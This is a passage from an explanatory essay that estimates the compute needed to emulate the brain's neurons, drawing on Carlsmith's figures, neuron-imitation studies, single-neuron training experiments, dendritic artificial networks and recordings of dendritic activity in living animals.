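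We can use the models' published sizes to calculate how much compute they need. The smallest has 2,925 synapses, since most inputs feed more than one branch. Each synapse needs four operations per millisecond (to fade the trace, weight the input, add it and sum the branch), for a total of 11,700 FLOP. The model's small network has 60 inputs, 30 hidden units and 15 outputs, so it needs 2,250 multiply-adds, or 4,500 FLOP. The remaining steps add a few hundred more, bringing the total to about 16,500 FLOP per millisecond.

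The table applies the same arithmetic to the other models, multiplying by 1e11 neurons as in Carlsmith's calculation. The figures below the first row are illustrations and do not come from Spieler and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for 1e11 cells | Orders of magnitude saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | About 10 million | 2e10 | 2e21 | 0 |
| LSTM | 266,000 | 5e8 | 5e19 | 1.6 |
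| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 1.1e8 | 1.1e19 | 2.3 |
| ELM neuron with branches | 8,104 | 2.5e7 | 2.5e18 | 2.9 |
| Smallest ELM neuron | 5,329 | 1.7e7 | 1.7e18 | 3.1 |
| Smallest ELM neuron, synapses updated only when spikes arrive | 5,329 | 5e6 | 5e17 | 3.6 |

The last row uses a shortcut that reduces the computation for synapses, which makes up about 70% of the smallest model's total. Most synapses receive no spike in a given millisecond, and all the traces fade at the same rate, so a programmer could add each spike to its branch's total on arrival and fade that total once per millisecond. This would reduce the model's computation to about 5,000 FLOP per millisecond without changing its predictions.

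The estimate therefore falls by more than three orders of magnitude, to 5e17 FLOP/s, without any new facts about neurons. The new figure is about five times the top of Carlsmith's range.

### How accurate does the imitation need to be?

The target for all of these models is an AUC of about 0.991, because that is roughly what the convolutional network achieved. Nobody has shown that the brain needs its neurons to be that predictable, or that this much accuracy is enough.

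Spieler and colleagues also fitted an integrate-and-fire neuron to the same data. It scored 0.9117, and its typical voltage error was 2.29 millivolts, compared with 0.66 for the smallest ELM neuron. They think the model may never have reached its firing threshold, so some of this shortfall may come from the training. An ELM neuron with one memory unit and a plain weighted sum of its inputs scored 0.9255.

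By the figures Carlsmith uses, an integrate-and-fire neuron needs 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s, not counting the additions at its synapses. Raising the AUC from 0.91 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the compute by several hundred, even with the model in the table that needs the least compute. Whether the extra accuracy justifies that increase depends on what it does for the brain.

Other simplified models may capture much of what dendrites do with less computation. Carlsmith cites a 2019 study, whose lead author is also named Li, that keeps the point neuron's single voltage and adds one current to represent how synapses on the dendrites affect one another. The model captures the voltage response at the soma. In a 2018 study that he also lists, Ujfalussy and colleagues added up the inputs to a model layer 2/3 cell and applied one nonlinear rule to the total. This predicted the cell's voltage with more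 than 90% accuracy when the inputs resembled those in a living brain.

Tests on real cells are rarer and give lower scores. Naud and colleagues (2014), whose study is also on Carlsmith's list, injected varying currents into the soma and apical dendrite of layer 5 cells and modelled each cell with just two compartments. The model matched about 50% of the spikes. A neuron doesn't respond in exactly the same way each time, and after they allowed for this, the score was 72%.

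Some evidence suggests that the brain doesn't depend on the exact timing of every spike. In one large simulated network that Carlsmith describes, changing a single spike reorganised all of the network's activity within half a second. If the brain relied on exact firing patterns, its own noise would badly disrupt it. Carlsmith guesses that average firing rates are enough in many settings but not all. Barn owls, for example, use very precise spike timing to locate sounds.

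A high average score can also hide important errors. Stephen Baccus, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, warned that standard measures of fit ignore what a signal means, so a model of the visual system could score well and still miss a tiger in the bushes.

### Are human neurons harder to imitate?

The layer 5 cell in these experiments came from a rat. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, applied the method to human neurons as well. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final paper in July 2026 as *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*, with Beniaguev, Segev and London as coauthors.

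They built models of 12 rat and 12 human pyramidal cells and adjusted the inputs so that each fired about once a second. Instead of looking for the smallest network that could imitate each cell, they trained a three-layer convolutional network of the same depth and width on all of them and measured how well it did. They converted its AUC into a Functional Complexity Index:

index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

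An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives an index of 1. The rat cells averaged 0.22 and the human cells 0.38. The researchers released the values for individual cells on Hugging Face in *FCI neuron TCNs*. The highest rat value is 0.25 and the lowest human value is 0.31, so the two ranges do not overlap.

The averages convert back to AUCs of about 0.997 for rat cells and 0.994 for human cells. The network made roughly twice as many ranking errors on the human cells, but it did well on both.

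Dendrite size explained much of the difference between the species. Total dendritic area alone accounted for 74% of the variation in the index across cells. Synapses were the other main factor. In the models, human cells had stronger excitatory synapses, and their NMDA receptors responded more steeply to voltage. Either feature alone raised the index only slightly, but together they raised it a lot. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, the gap shrank but did not disappear.

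The synapse settings are open to dispute. Aizenbud and colleagues note that the data they used conflict with Testa-Silva and colleagues' finding of a higher threshold for NMDA spikes in human dendrites. Aizenbud and colleagues also modeled the dendrites without active channels, because well-tested human models that include them are rare. The comparison therefore leaves out calcium spikes and the spikes that weaken as input grows.

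The university's press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (Steigman, 2026), says that human neurons can perform more complex computations than those of "other mammals". Rats were the only other mammals in the study. The release also describes a single human neuron as equivalent to a deep neural network, which goes beyond what the index measures.

The ranking measures how much accuracy a network of fixed depth and width loses on each cell. It can't be converted into FLOP, because nobody has worked out how much larger the network would need to be to imitate human cells as accurately as it imitates rat cells. An index of 0.38 also doesn't mean 1.7 times the compute of an index of 0.22, because the index measures error on a logarithmic scale.

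The index also depends on the kind of network, as Aizenbud and colleagues acknowledge. The ranking of the cells stayed almost the same when they used networks with two or seven layers. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports a lower AUC for a human cell than for a rat cell at every depth tested. But these were all convolutional networks, which Spieler and colleagues had already shown to be inefficient at imitating a neuron. With a network that has a memory, the human cells might be only slightly harder to imitate, or much harder.

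The details of the simulated cell matter too. One of the rat cells was a layer 5 cell from the same source as the one Beniaguev and colleagues used, but it had passive dendrites and different synapses. A three-layer network imitated it with an AUC of about 0.997, higher than the seven-layer network's score in 2020. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the two studies used different inputs, but the need for seven layers may depend heavily on how the modellers set up the original cell.

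### What a neuron can do and what it takes to predict it

Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound. Failing to train a smaller network to do the same job does not prove that none exists. They expected further searching to yield more compact models and released their data to encourage it. Spieler and colleagues later found a more compact model, and there may be others.

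The network's size is an upper bound only for the simulated cell, at the chosen accuracy and with random inputs. A real neuron could be harder to imitate, because the simulation leaves out learning and many slow chemical changes. Real inputs might also set off more local spikes if synapses that are active together sit side by side. But a neuron may receive only a narrow range of inputs, and a model that handled only those could be smaller.

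Even if we knew exactly how much compute it takes to imitate a neuron, we would not know how much useful computation the neuron does. Carlsmith points out that if predicting one system requires another, the first can't necessarily do everything the second can. For example, it may take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work.

Transistors are a closer comparison. An accurate model of the currents in one transistor takes several equations and many parameters. But a digital chip uses its transistors as switches, so a simulation of what the chip computes can leave out nearly everything except whether each one is on or off. Much of the detail in a neuron's response could similarly be a result of how the cell is built, and either have no effect on the rest of the brain or average out.

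It might also take many biological neurons to reproduce the precise multiplications of one artificial unit, but that would not show that the unit was more powerful than a neuron. Beniaguev and colleagues did not test how many neurons this would take. They also imitated one cell at a time, and a network might need less computation per cell if it had to reproduce only what a large group of neurons achieves together.

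But unlike a hurricane, a neuron can learn. Experience changes its synapses, so if its dendrites can compute something useful, the neuron could learn to use it. The imitation results weakly support this idea. If one artificial unit had been enough to imitate the layer 5 cell, there would be little reason to think that its dendrites added much. However, we would expect a biological cell to be hard to predict in detail whether or not the detail was useful.

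A neuron is also limited in what it could learn. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that, in their account, learning can change only the synapses, which correspond to the network's first layer. The cell's shape and channels fix everything after that. The convolutional network has about 10 million adjustable numbers, while the simulated cell has only 1,278 adjustable synapses, so the cell can't do everything that a seven-layer network can.

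Beniaguev and colleagues propose a direct test that uses the network to teach a neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith thinks success at a task believed to require a very large network would be very strong evidence that simple models underestimate neurons. Christiano told him he was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could classify handwritten digits.

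## What can a single neuron be trained to compute?

Training a neuron to do a task tests its abilities more directly than training a network to imitate the neuron. If the neuron can learn to recognise a handwritten digit, its complexity supports a computation that a brain could use. A replacement for the neuron might have to do the same task, so we can look for the machine that does it with the least compute.

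Beniaguev and colleagues proposed this test in 2020, and Beniaguev developed the idea further in his doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). Aizenbud, Beniaguev and colleagues ran the test in *What can a neuron compute* (2026), using a detailed computer model of a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell rather than a living neuron.

### Training a cell through its digital twin

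Training a pyramidal cell to compute something means finding suitable strengths and positions for its thousands of synapses. Engineers train artificial networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the network's output to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter that error. These rates of change, called gradients, are hard to calculate for a detailed neuron model because it has hundreds of linked compartments and produces all-or-nothing spikes.

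The new method, TwinProp, gets the gradients from a copy of the cell:

1. Train a deep neural network to imitate the detailed neuron to the millisecond. This network is the cell's digital twin.
2. Give the twin inputs from a task, such as sounds to classify, and compare its output with the right answer.
3. Work backwards through the twin to find how changing the strength or position of each synapse would reduce the error, and adjust the synapses accordingly.
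4. After many rounds, copy the strengths and positions into the detailed model and test it.

The twin's internal weights have to stay fixed after the first step because they represent the cell's shape and ion channels. The last step matters because training might exploit small errors in the twin that the detailed model does not have.

The trained cell classified natural images and sounds with high accuracy. It clearly outperformed two kinds of point neuron, a perceptron (a weighted sum with a threshold) and a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It also solved exclusive-or, 10-bit parity and random Boolean tasks, which assign an arbitrary yes or no to each input pattern.

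Performance dropped markedly when Aizenbud and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors' nonlinearity and other voltage-dependent mechanisms, or collapsed the dendrites' structure. Harder tasks also involved nonlinear events spread more widely over the cell. These findings suggest that much of the computation took place in the dendrites. Removing a mechanism is most informative if the cell is then retrained, since a cell tuned to work with certain channels will tend to fail without them.

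To estimate compute, though, we need to know how many point neurons it would take to match the trained cell. Showing that the cell outperforms one point neuron is not enough, because several point neurons can also do things that one cannot.

### What the same tasks cost a conventional network

The 10-bit parity task is to determine whether an odd number of ten inputs are on. Changing any one input changes the answer, so a unit that ignores one of them can do no better than chance. A single threshold unit can get at most 638 of the 1,024 possible patterns right, or 62%. It can reach that score by firing whenever at least five inputs are on.

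A small network can solve the problem exactly. Suppose it has ten hidden units that each add up all ten inputs. The first fires if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are on, and so on. If m inputs are on, the first m units fire. The output unit adds the first unit's signal, subtracts the second's, adds the third's and so on, which leaves 1 if m is odd and 0 if it is even.

The hidden units need 100 additions and 10 comparisons with a threshold, and the output needs another 10 additions or subtractions, or 120 operations in total. But all ten hidden units calculate the same sum, so a programmer could calculate it once. Counting the active inputs and checking whether the count is odd would take even fewer operations. The figures in this table are illustrative and do not come from the TwinProp study.

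| Method | Operations per answer | Multiple of one point neuron |
|---|---|---|
| One point neuron (cannot solve the task) | 10 + 1 = 11 | 1 |
| Ten hidden units with separate sums | 100 + 10 + 10 = 120 | 11 |
| Ten hidden units with a shared sum | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 3 |
| Count the inputs and check for an odd number | 10 + 1 = 11 | 1 |

The multiplier for a neuron that computes 10-bit parity is therefore about 11 if it must be replaced with ordinary point neurons, and about 1 if any method will do. Carlsmith's spike-count estimate of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s comes to between 100 and 1 million FLOP/s for each of 1e11 neurons. Even with the larger multiplier, the compute needed is within that range. Replacing a neuron that gave ten parity answers a second with the 120-operation network would take 1,200 FLOP/s.

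With n inputs, the network with separate sums needs about n times as much computation as a point neuron. A cell that could compute parity over 1,000 inputs would therefore have a multiplier of about 1,000 on this measure, though counting the active inputs would still take little computation. Random Boolean tasks have no comparable arithmetic shortcut. But with only ten inputs, a computer can store all 1,024 answers and look up the right one, which takes memory but almost no FLOP.

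Image tasks are harder to convert into compute because the result depends on how much the images are processed before they reach the neuron. Jones and Kording (2020), in *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?* (journal version 2021), give a rough guide. They modelled a neuron's dendrites as a branching artificial network in which each node combines two inputs, applies a simple nonlinear rule and passes the result towards the soma. They also joined up to 32 copies of this tree at one soma and gave each copy the same image, since an axon often makes several synapses on the same cell.

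Jones and Kording tested the model neuron on seven image collections. In each, it had to tell apart only the two classes that a linear classifier separated least well, such as two of the ten handwritten digits in MNIST. They used the linear classifier as a stand-in for a point neuron, and compared the trees with ordinary networks that had the same number of weights.

| Task | Linear classifier | One tree | 32 trees | Network with two hidden units |
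|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 5 (MNIST) | 87.5% | 92.2% | 96.4% | 95.5% |
| Letters E and H (EMNIST) | 58.2% | 85.2% | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| Digits 3 and 5 (USPS) | 83.6% | 82.2% | 89.8% | 89.7% |
| Cats and dogs (CIFAR-10) | 52.5% | 56.1% | 57.8% | 55.9% |

One tree usually beat the linear classifier, and 32 trees did better than one. But a conventional network with only two hidden units came within two percentage points of the 32 trees on all four of these tasks. No model did much better than guessing on cats and dogs. The linear classifier may have been a weak baseline, because each trial used only a tenth of the training images and linear classifiers do badly when they have few images relative to the number of pixels.

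A tree with n inputs has 2n − 1 weights, or about two per synapse, while a point neuron has one. Thirty-two trees that each take 1,024 pixels as input have 65,504 weights, about 64 times as many as a single weighted sum of the pixels, but they would also need 32,768 synapses, and a typical neuron has 1,000 to 10,000. The spike-count estimate already includes computation for every synapse, so on that basis the dendrites double the computation for each pass through the cell. The increase would be larger if a model had to update every branch each millisecond, whether or not any spikes arrived.

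Exclusive-or and parity need only tiny networks, so they are not the kind of task that Carlsmith thought would count strongly against simple models of neurons. Recognising natural images might be that kind of task if the neuron worked from raw pixels, but not if earlier processing had already extracted the relevant features.

### Could a living neuron find these settings?

TwinProp searches for good settings using backpropagation, a calculation that a brain could not perform in the same way. The change at each synapse depends on errors elsewhere in the network and on the strengths of the connections in between. As von Hünerbein and colleagues explain, a synapse has no obvious access to either. The error also becomes available only after the signal has passed through the network, when the synapse may already be handling a different input.

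Their reply is that dendrites can supply the missing information. In one of the simplest models they review, a teaching signal pushes the soma's activity towards a target, and each synapse on the dendrite changes according to the rule

weight change ∝ (soma's firing rate − rate predicted from the dendrite's voltage) × input's firing rate

Other models use a separate compartment to hold an error signal from higher brain areas, and some approximate backpropagation through several layers of neurons.

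Models with one or two dendritic compartments do not explain how a cell could tune hundreds of separate branches. Bicknell and Häusser (2021) address that problem more directly in *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*. They used the equations for current flow in a detailed model of a pyramidal cell to work out how each synapse should change, given its nonlinear interactions with the others. They then found an approximation that uses only signals available at the synapse. Using this approximation, the model cell learned to spike for certain combinations of input patterns and stay silent for others, which requires nonlinear processing.

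So biological learning might find some useful nonlinear settings without a digital twin, but this doesn't show that it could find the settings for 10-bit parity. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) extends the approach to whole networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, which learned to classify handwritten digits using a dendrite-based rule. Because the whole network learned the task, we can't infer from this result how much any one cell can learn.

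A neuron also needs the right inputs in the right places. TwinProp can move synapses around the simulated dendrites, but a living neuron can only connect with axons that pass close enough. This could be a serious restriction, because when Jones and colleagues fixed their model neurons' synapses in random positions, performance on their sorting task fell towards chance.

Real connections change, however. Jones and Kording cite a 1997 experiment in which a procedure that strengthens synapses also produced a sixfold increase in axon terminals making more than one contact with the same dendrite. More complex neurons may also depend less on which inputs they get. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) trained networks of ELM neurons, the compact model from the imitation experiments, to recognise spoken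 digits. The networks did better when each neuron received neighbouring sound frequencies rather than a random selection, but the advantage disappeared when the neurons had enough memory units. The experiment varied which inputs a neuron received but not where on the dendrites they arrived.

Noise is another obstacle, since synapses are unreliable. Aizenbud and colleagues describe their trained cell as robust to noise. In *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*, Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026) trained networks on clean images and then added noise to the pixels. When the noise was strong, point neurons did better than neurons with dendrites, which suggests that dividing inputs among many branches may reduce robustness to strong noise.

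This is probably because a large pool of inputs averages out random errors better than a small one. In one type of network, spreading the same 6,000 synapses over two compartments instead of 120 raised accuracy under strong noise by 13.9 percentage points. Pixel noise is only a rough stand-in for unreliable synapses, and a neuron that learned under noisy conditions might arrange its inputs differently.

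At least one experiment has tested a computation of this kind in real cells. Techno-Science's *Biological neurons are more skilled at logic than expected* (2025) describes work by several French laboratories, which used lasers to release glutamate onto isolated neurons. The neurons had to respond only when inputs representing shapes arrived together with inputs representing colours, and they did. No single point neuron can solve this type of problem. Because the experimenters controlled the stimulation, the result shows that real dendrites can perform the computation, but not whether a neuron would learn to perform it.

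There is also evidence that neurons seldom use such abilities. Scientific Frontline's *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026) reports research in which simple interactions between one input and one output explained up to 90% of a neuron's activity. This makes it less likely that most neurons routinely compute functions like parity. The remaining activity could still be important, since a neuron could behave simply most of the time but depend on its dendrites in the cases that matter most.

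### Dendrites or more neurons for the same cost?

Even if a neuron can learn more than a point neuron, an engineer could compensate by using more point neurons. A compute estimate therefore depends on whether a network of complex units performs better than a network of simple ones that takes the same compute to run.

In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024, journal version 2025), Chavlis and Poirazi built networks with two features of real dendrites: each branch received only some of the inputs, and each soma received signals only from its own branches. On several image-classification tasks, these networks outperformed conventional ones while using significantly fewer trainable parameters. They were also less prone to overfitting (learning quirks of the training images that do not carry over to new ones).

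This advantage might come from restricting the connections, whether or not the branches are nonlinear. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, which Poirazi also coauthored. They replaced the point neurons in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, with neurons whose branches each applied a nonlinear rule, and used fewer neurons to keep the total computation the same.

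For example, a layer of eight point neurons with eight inputs each has 64 weights. A layer of four neurons also has 64 weights if each neuron has four branches and each branch has four inputs. In general, giving each neuron K branches can reduce the number of neurons needed for the same number of weights by a factor of √K.

Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, stayed about the same until the dendritic network had fewer than a quarter as many neurons as the original. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern after removing 85% of the weights. When the network had a quarter as many neurons, each one had 16 branches and replaced four point neurons, but it also had four times as many weights. The multiplier is therefore four per neuron but one per weight. The spike-count estimate counts synapses, so a result like this would not raise it.

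Wu and colleagues think the real benefit of dendrites is that fewer neurons have to send signals to one another. According to figures they cite, fetching two numbers from a computer's memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Dendrites might help a brain a great deal by reducing the need for long axons, but FLOP/s do not measure that benefit.

Safaai and colleagues found that the benefit of dendrites depends on the network and the task. Dendrites improved image classification in small populations of neurons with a limited number of synapses, but the benefit shrank as the population grew. Classification also improved when each branch sampled a small region of the image. Arranging the same number of compartments in more successive stages did not improve accuracy on clean images, and usually reduced it.

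Safaai and colleagues also replaced two large layers of AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, with 4,096 dendritic neurons and a smaller population of inhibitory ones. With about 1.4 million parameters left after training, the best dendritic version was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than a conventional replacement with similarly sparse connections. But conventional layers did about as well when the researchers started from AlexNet's existing weights, removed most of them and retrained the rest. The dendritic version also needed many more candidate connections during training than it kept afterward.

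Other tasks favour dendrites more strongly. Jones and colleagues used a task that depends entirely on relationships between inputs. Neurons with several stages of branches outperformed conventional networks with the same number of parameters on this task, until the larger models stopped improving. Flattening the trees removed the advantage. Together with the image results, this suggests that extra stages help when a task requires relating inputs to one another, and otherwise only lengthen the signal's path.

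Dendrites may also help a network learn several tasks at once. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) compares a network that has active dendrites and sparse activity to a conventional network with 500,000 more nonzero parameters. The dendritic network did far better at learning multiple tasks by trial and error, because training on one task interfered less with the others. Enlarging the conventional network did not solve the problem. But the design relied on both dendrites and sparse activity, and engineers might reduce interference in other ways.

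Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, looked for the best division of a fixed budget between the number of neurons and the complexity of each one. They used ELM neurons, whose complexity they could adjust by changing the number of memory units. The budget is

P = N(k + c)

where P is the number of parameters, N is the number of neurons, k is the number of parameters inside each neuron, and c is the number for its connections. Making each neuron more complex therefore leaves fewer neurons.

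The best networks had neurons of intermediate complexity, both for adding two spoken digits and for predicting the next character of Wikipedia text. On the text task, the best design had 512 neurons with 15 memory units each, and with four times as many parameters, it had 1,024 neurons with 25 each. Spieler and colleagues found a similar optimum when they fixed the number of FLOP instead of the number of parameters.

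They explain the result with a formula for the useful information in a layer of neurons:

information = ½ × Σ log₂(1 + s(k) × i^(−β)), summed over i = 1 to N

Here s(k) is the strength of each neuron's signal relative to its errors. It rises with the neuron's complexity until it reaches a ceiling. The term i^(−β) gets smaller with each added neuron, because later neurons increasingly repeat what earlier ones represent. Performance suffers when neurons are very simple, because each signal is too inaccurate, and when they are very complex, because there are too few of them to represent everything the task requires. After Spieler and colleagues fitted the formula's constants to the text results, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the networks' performance.

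If brains face the same trade-off, replacing complex neurons with very simple ones would take some extra compute. The best designs had about as many memory units as the 15 to 20 that were enough to imitate a rat layer 5 cell, but this may be a coincidence, because the best number changes with the budget. The main results all come from ELM networks, though in preliminary tests Spieler and colleagues saw a similar trade-off between the number and size of processing modules in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Engineers may therefore be able to get the benefits of complex units by grouping simple ones, without copying dendrites.

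## Do dendrites act independently in living animals?

Most of the evidence so far comes from brain slices, isolated cells and computer models, where an experimenter or a program chose the inputs. In a living animal, thousands of synapses are active in patterns that nobody fully knows. Inhibition varies from moment to moment, and chemicals that vary with brain state change how dendrites respond. A dendritic spike that is easy to trigger in a slice might be rare in the animal or occur only when the soma is firing anyway.

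Recordings would have to detect frequent local events to show that dendrites act as separate units, since a model can ignore rare ones. Some of these events would have to occur without a spike at the soma. Otherwise, a model that already tracks the soma's spikes could predict them with little extra computation. The events would also have to matter for behaviour, either by changing when the cell fires or by changing its synapses so that it fires differently later. By Carlsmith's reasoning, a model can leave out anything inside a cell that never affects the signals the cell sends.

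### Dendrites that fire more often than somas

An ordinary electrode has to pierce a dendrite to measure its voltage, and the movements of an active animal soon kill the pierced dendrite. In *Dynamics of cortical dendritic membrane potential and spikes in freely behaving rats*, Moore, Ravassard and colleagues (2017) avoided this by using tetrodes, bundles of four fine wires that normally pick up spikes from outside nearby cells. After surgery, glial cells form a sheath around the wires. Occasionally the sheath seems to trap a piece of dendrite against the tips, so the wires can record its voltage without piercing it. They obtained 25 such recordings from 194 tetrodes in nine rats, and the longest lasted four days.

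These dendrites fired far more often than somas usually do. Their median rate was about 7 spikes a second in deep sleep and 12.8 while the rats moved around. Nearby pyramidal cells had a median rate of 2 spikes a second during movement, about a sixth of the dendrites' rate. The paper's summary gives a ratio of five for sleep and ten for exploration, though the ratio for exploration is higher than these medians imply. Between spikes, the dendrites' voltage varied over a range several times the height of the spikes, and the firing rate rose smoothly with the voltage.

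Some of this activity was related to behaviour. The team mapped how firing varied with the animal's movements, such as turning left at speed. The relationship was significant in 10 of 24 maps of dendritic spikes, compared with 146 of 245 maps from pyramidal somas. The somas' activity best matched movements about 140 milliseconds later, while the dendrites' activity did not clearly lead movement. Moore and colleagues suggest that the cell turns information about the present into a prediction. But with only ten significant maps of dendritic spikes, the data don't rule out the same lead in the dendrites.

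A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the somas belonged to other cells, so we can't tell from the recordings how many of a dendrite's spikes came with a spike from its own soma. The team also recognised dendrites partly by their broad, large spikes, so they may have missed dendrites that rarely fired. They argue that damage didn't cause the high rates, because the signals stayed stable for hours or days. They also argue that the spikes' shape is consistent with their starting far out on a pyramidal cell's dendrites.

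If dendritic spikes are this common, they could use much of the brain's energy, as Moore and colleagues point out. That would leave less energy for spikes in axons, which would lower the energy-based estimate of firing rates in Carlsmith's budget. Each synapse would receive fewer spikes on average, even though there would be more activity inside each cell.

### Dendrites that change before or after the soma

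Researchers can compare the dendrites and soma of the same cell with voltage imaging, which uses molecules that change brightness as the voltage across the membrane changes. *Parallel independent voltage computing along dendrites of CA3 pyramidal neurons* (Noguchi, Terada and colleagues, 2026) reports voltage imaging in mice that navigated virtual environments to find water. The team, led by Attila Losonczy, a neuroscientist at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, recorded from pyramidal cells in CA3, a region of the hippocampus whose neurons connect heavily to one another. The cells were place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location.

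In familiar environments, the dendrites generally did the same as the soma, according to UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026). They separated when something changed:

- When the researchers moved the reward, the soma quickly adjusted its activity, but some dendrites kept their earlier pattern.
- When the mice entered a new environment, some dendrites changed first. The soma adopted the new pattern only after the mice had explored repeatedly.

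Mesa (2026) reports in *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* that dendrites near the soma changed faster than those farther away after the reward moved, but the distant dendrites changed first in a new environment. While the mice rested afterwards, dendrites that responded most strongly to the same places stayed coordinated during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of synchronised activity that researchers associate with memory.

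These results are better evidence of independence than the rat recordings, because the team could see when a dendrite's activity differed from that of its own soma. Losonczy told Scientific American, in *Neuroscientists have vastly underestimated brain cells' computing power*, that dendrites "dramatically expand" what a neuron can compute. But the team measured when and where dendrites were active, and estimating how much they compute from that takes a further argument.

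A dendrite's voltage partly reflects the signals it receives. If other cells had already learned the new environment, their signals could give a distant dendrite the new pattern before the soma had it, without the dendrite computing anything. Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, raised this possibility with Mesa, noting that CA3 cells are so densely connected that some of the apparent independence could come from the surrounding network.

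Evidence from CA1, a neighbouring region of the hippocampus, also suggests that dendrites are only partly independent. Using voltage imaging, Liao, Gonzalez and colleagues found that the separation between parts of a cell varied with the animal's behaviour and the state of the cell and its network (*Functional architecture of intracellular oscillations in hippocampal dendrites*, 2024). O'Hare and colleagues (2022) found that basal dendrites in CA1 were tuned to much the same places as their somas, while apical dendrites matched them less closely.

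O'Hare's team also deleted the gene *Pdzd8* in single cells, and this increased the release of calcium from stores inside those cells. The apical dendrites' preferred places then matched the soma's more closely, and the cells' preferences were more stable over time. This suggests that processes inside dendrites influence what the cell does, and it is stronger evidence than a correlation, though the deletion might have had other effects too.

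### Dendrites and somas that are active together

Two studies of layer 5 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice found much less independence. Both used calcium imaging, in which a protein glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell.

Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2019), in *Widespread and Highly Correlated Somato-dendritic Activity in Cortical Layer 5 Neurons*, compared somas with a point on the apical dendrite about 360 micrometres away. They found dendritic activity in all 156 cells whose somas were active. To measure how closely the two were linked, they calculated

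coupling = total size of events that appeared in both places ÷ total size of all events

where an event's size includes both its brightness and its duration. The typical result was about 97%. By simple count, only about 82% of dendritic events had a partner at the soma, so unpaired events were fairly common but small. Showing the mice films or letting them run increased the activity in both places without changing how well they matched.

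In *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons*, Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort (2019) imaged 70 branches farther out, in the tuft, across 14 neurons. Fewer than 3% of events appeared in one branch alone, and most of these were close to the limit of detection. In a comparison of pairs of branches, making detection more sensitive in one branch cut the share of single-branch events from 3.8% to 0.8%.

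In this study, nearly every event in the tuft also appeared at the soma, but about 40% of the soma's events faded before they reached the far tuft.

Dendrites that are closely coupled to the soma can still be active. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues tested the calcium signal in brain slices and found that it appeared when the dendrite produced its own spikes or when the soma fired a very fast burst. Slower firing at the soma and weak dendritic inputs produced almost no signal. The team therefore treats its results as evidence that active dendritic processing is widespread.

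Larkum and colleagues found that input to the tuft combines with a spike at the soma to produce a burst. This mechanism would also appear in these recordings as a coupled event, so the layer 5 results are stronger evidence against many independent branches than against dendritic computation in general. If the whole tuft usually acts as one unit, a model may need only one or two extra compartments per cell.

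Voltage imaging has since given a similar result in another type of cortical cell. In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) recorded from the somas and apical dendrites of layer 2/3 cells in the part of the mouse cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. In nine neurons in awake mice, brief events confined to one dendritic branch occurred about 3 times a minute, compared with about 77 times a minute for spikes travelling back from the soma. The team never saw a local event trigger a spike at the soma.

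The slower changes in voltage between spikes were less uniform across branches. In awake mice, voltages in branches more than 300 micrometres apart had a correlation of 0.50. Because of noise in the images, even identical voltages would have had a correlation of only about 0.85. Dividing 0.50 by 0.85 gives a rough corrected correlation of 0.59, which would mean that the voltage in one branch accounts for only about a third of the variance in the other.

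Wong-Campos and colleagues also used light to stimulate individual branches, and most of the response stayed in the targeted branch. They conclude that branches usually behave alike more because they receive similar inputs than because of the cell's electrical properties. If so, the same branches could act more independently when their inputs differ.

### Why the recordings disagree

The studies differ in several ways that could affect how independent dendrites appear.

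| Study | Cells | Signal | Records the same cell's soma? | Animals' activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Rat frontal and parietal cortex | Voltage at one point | No | Sleeping or moving freely |
| Noguchi and colleagues | Mouse hippocampus, CA3 | Voltage | Yes | Learning new reward sites and environments |
| Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues | Mouse visual cortex, layer 5 | Calcium | Yes | Resting or running, in darkness or watching films |
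| Francioni and colleagues | Mouse visual cortex, layer 5 | Calcium | Yes | Resting or running, in darkness or watching moving patterns |
| Wong-Campos and colleagues | Mouse whisker cortex, layer 2/3 | Voltage | Yes | Sitting quietly or anaesthetised |

Calcium imaging can miss many of the events that the rat study found. The spikes in the rats' dendrites rose in about half a millisecond, like sodium spikes, which calcium signals reveal poorly. The layer 5 studies therefore don't rule out frequent fast dendritic spikes.

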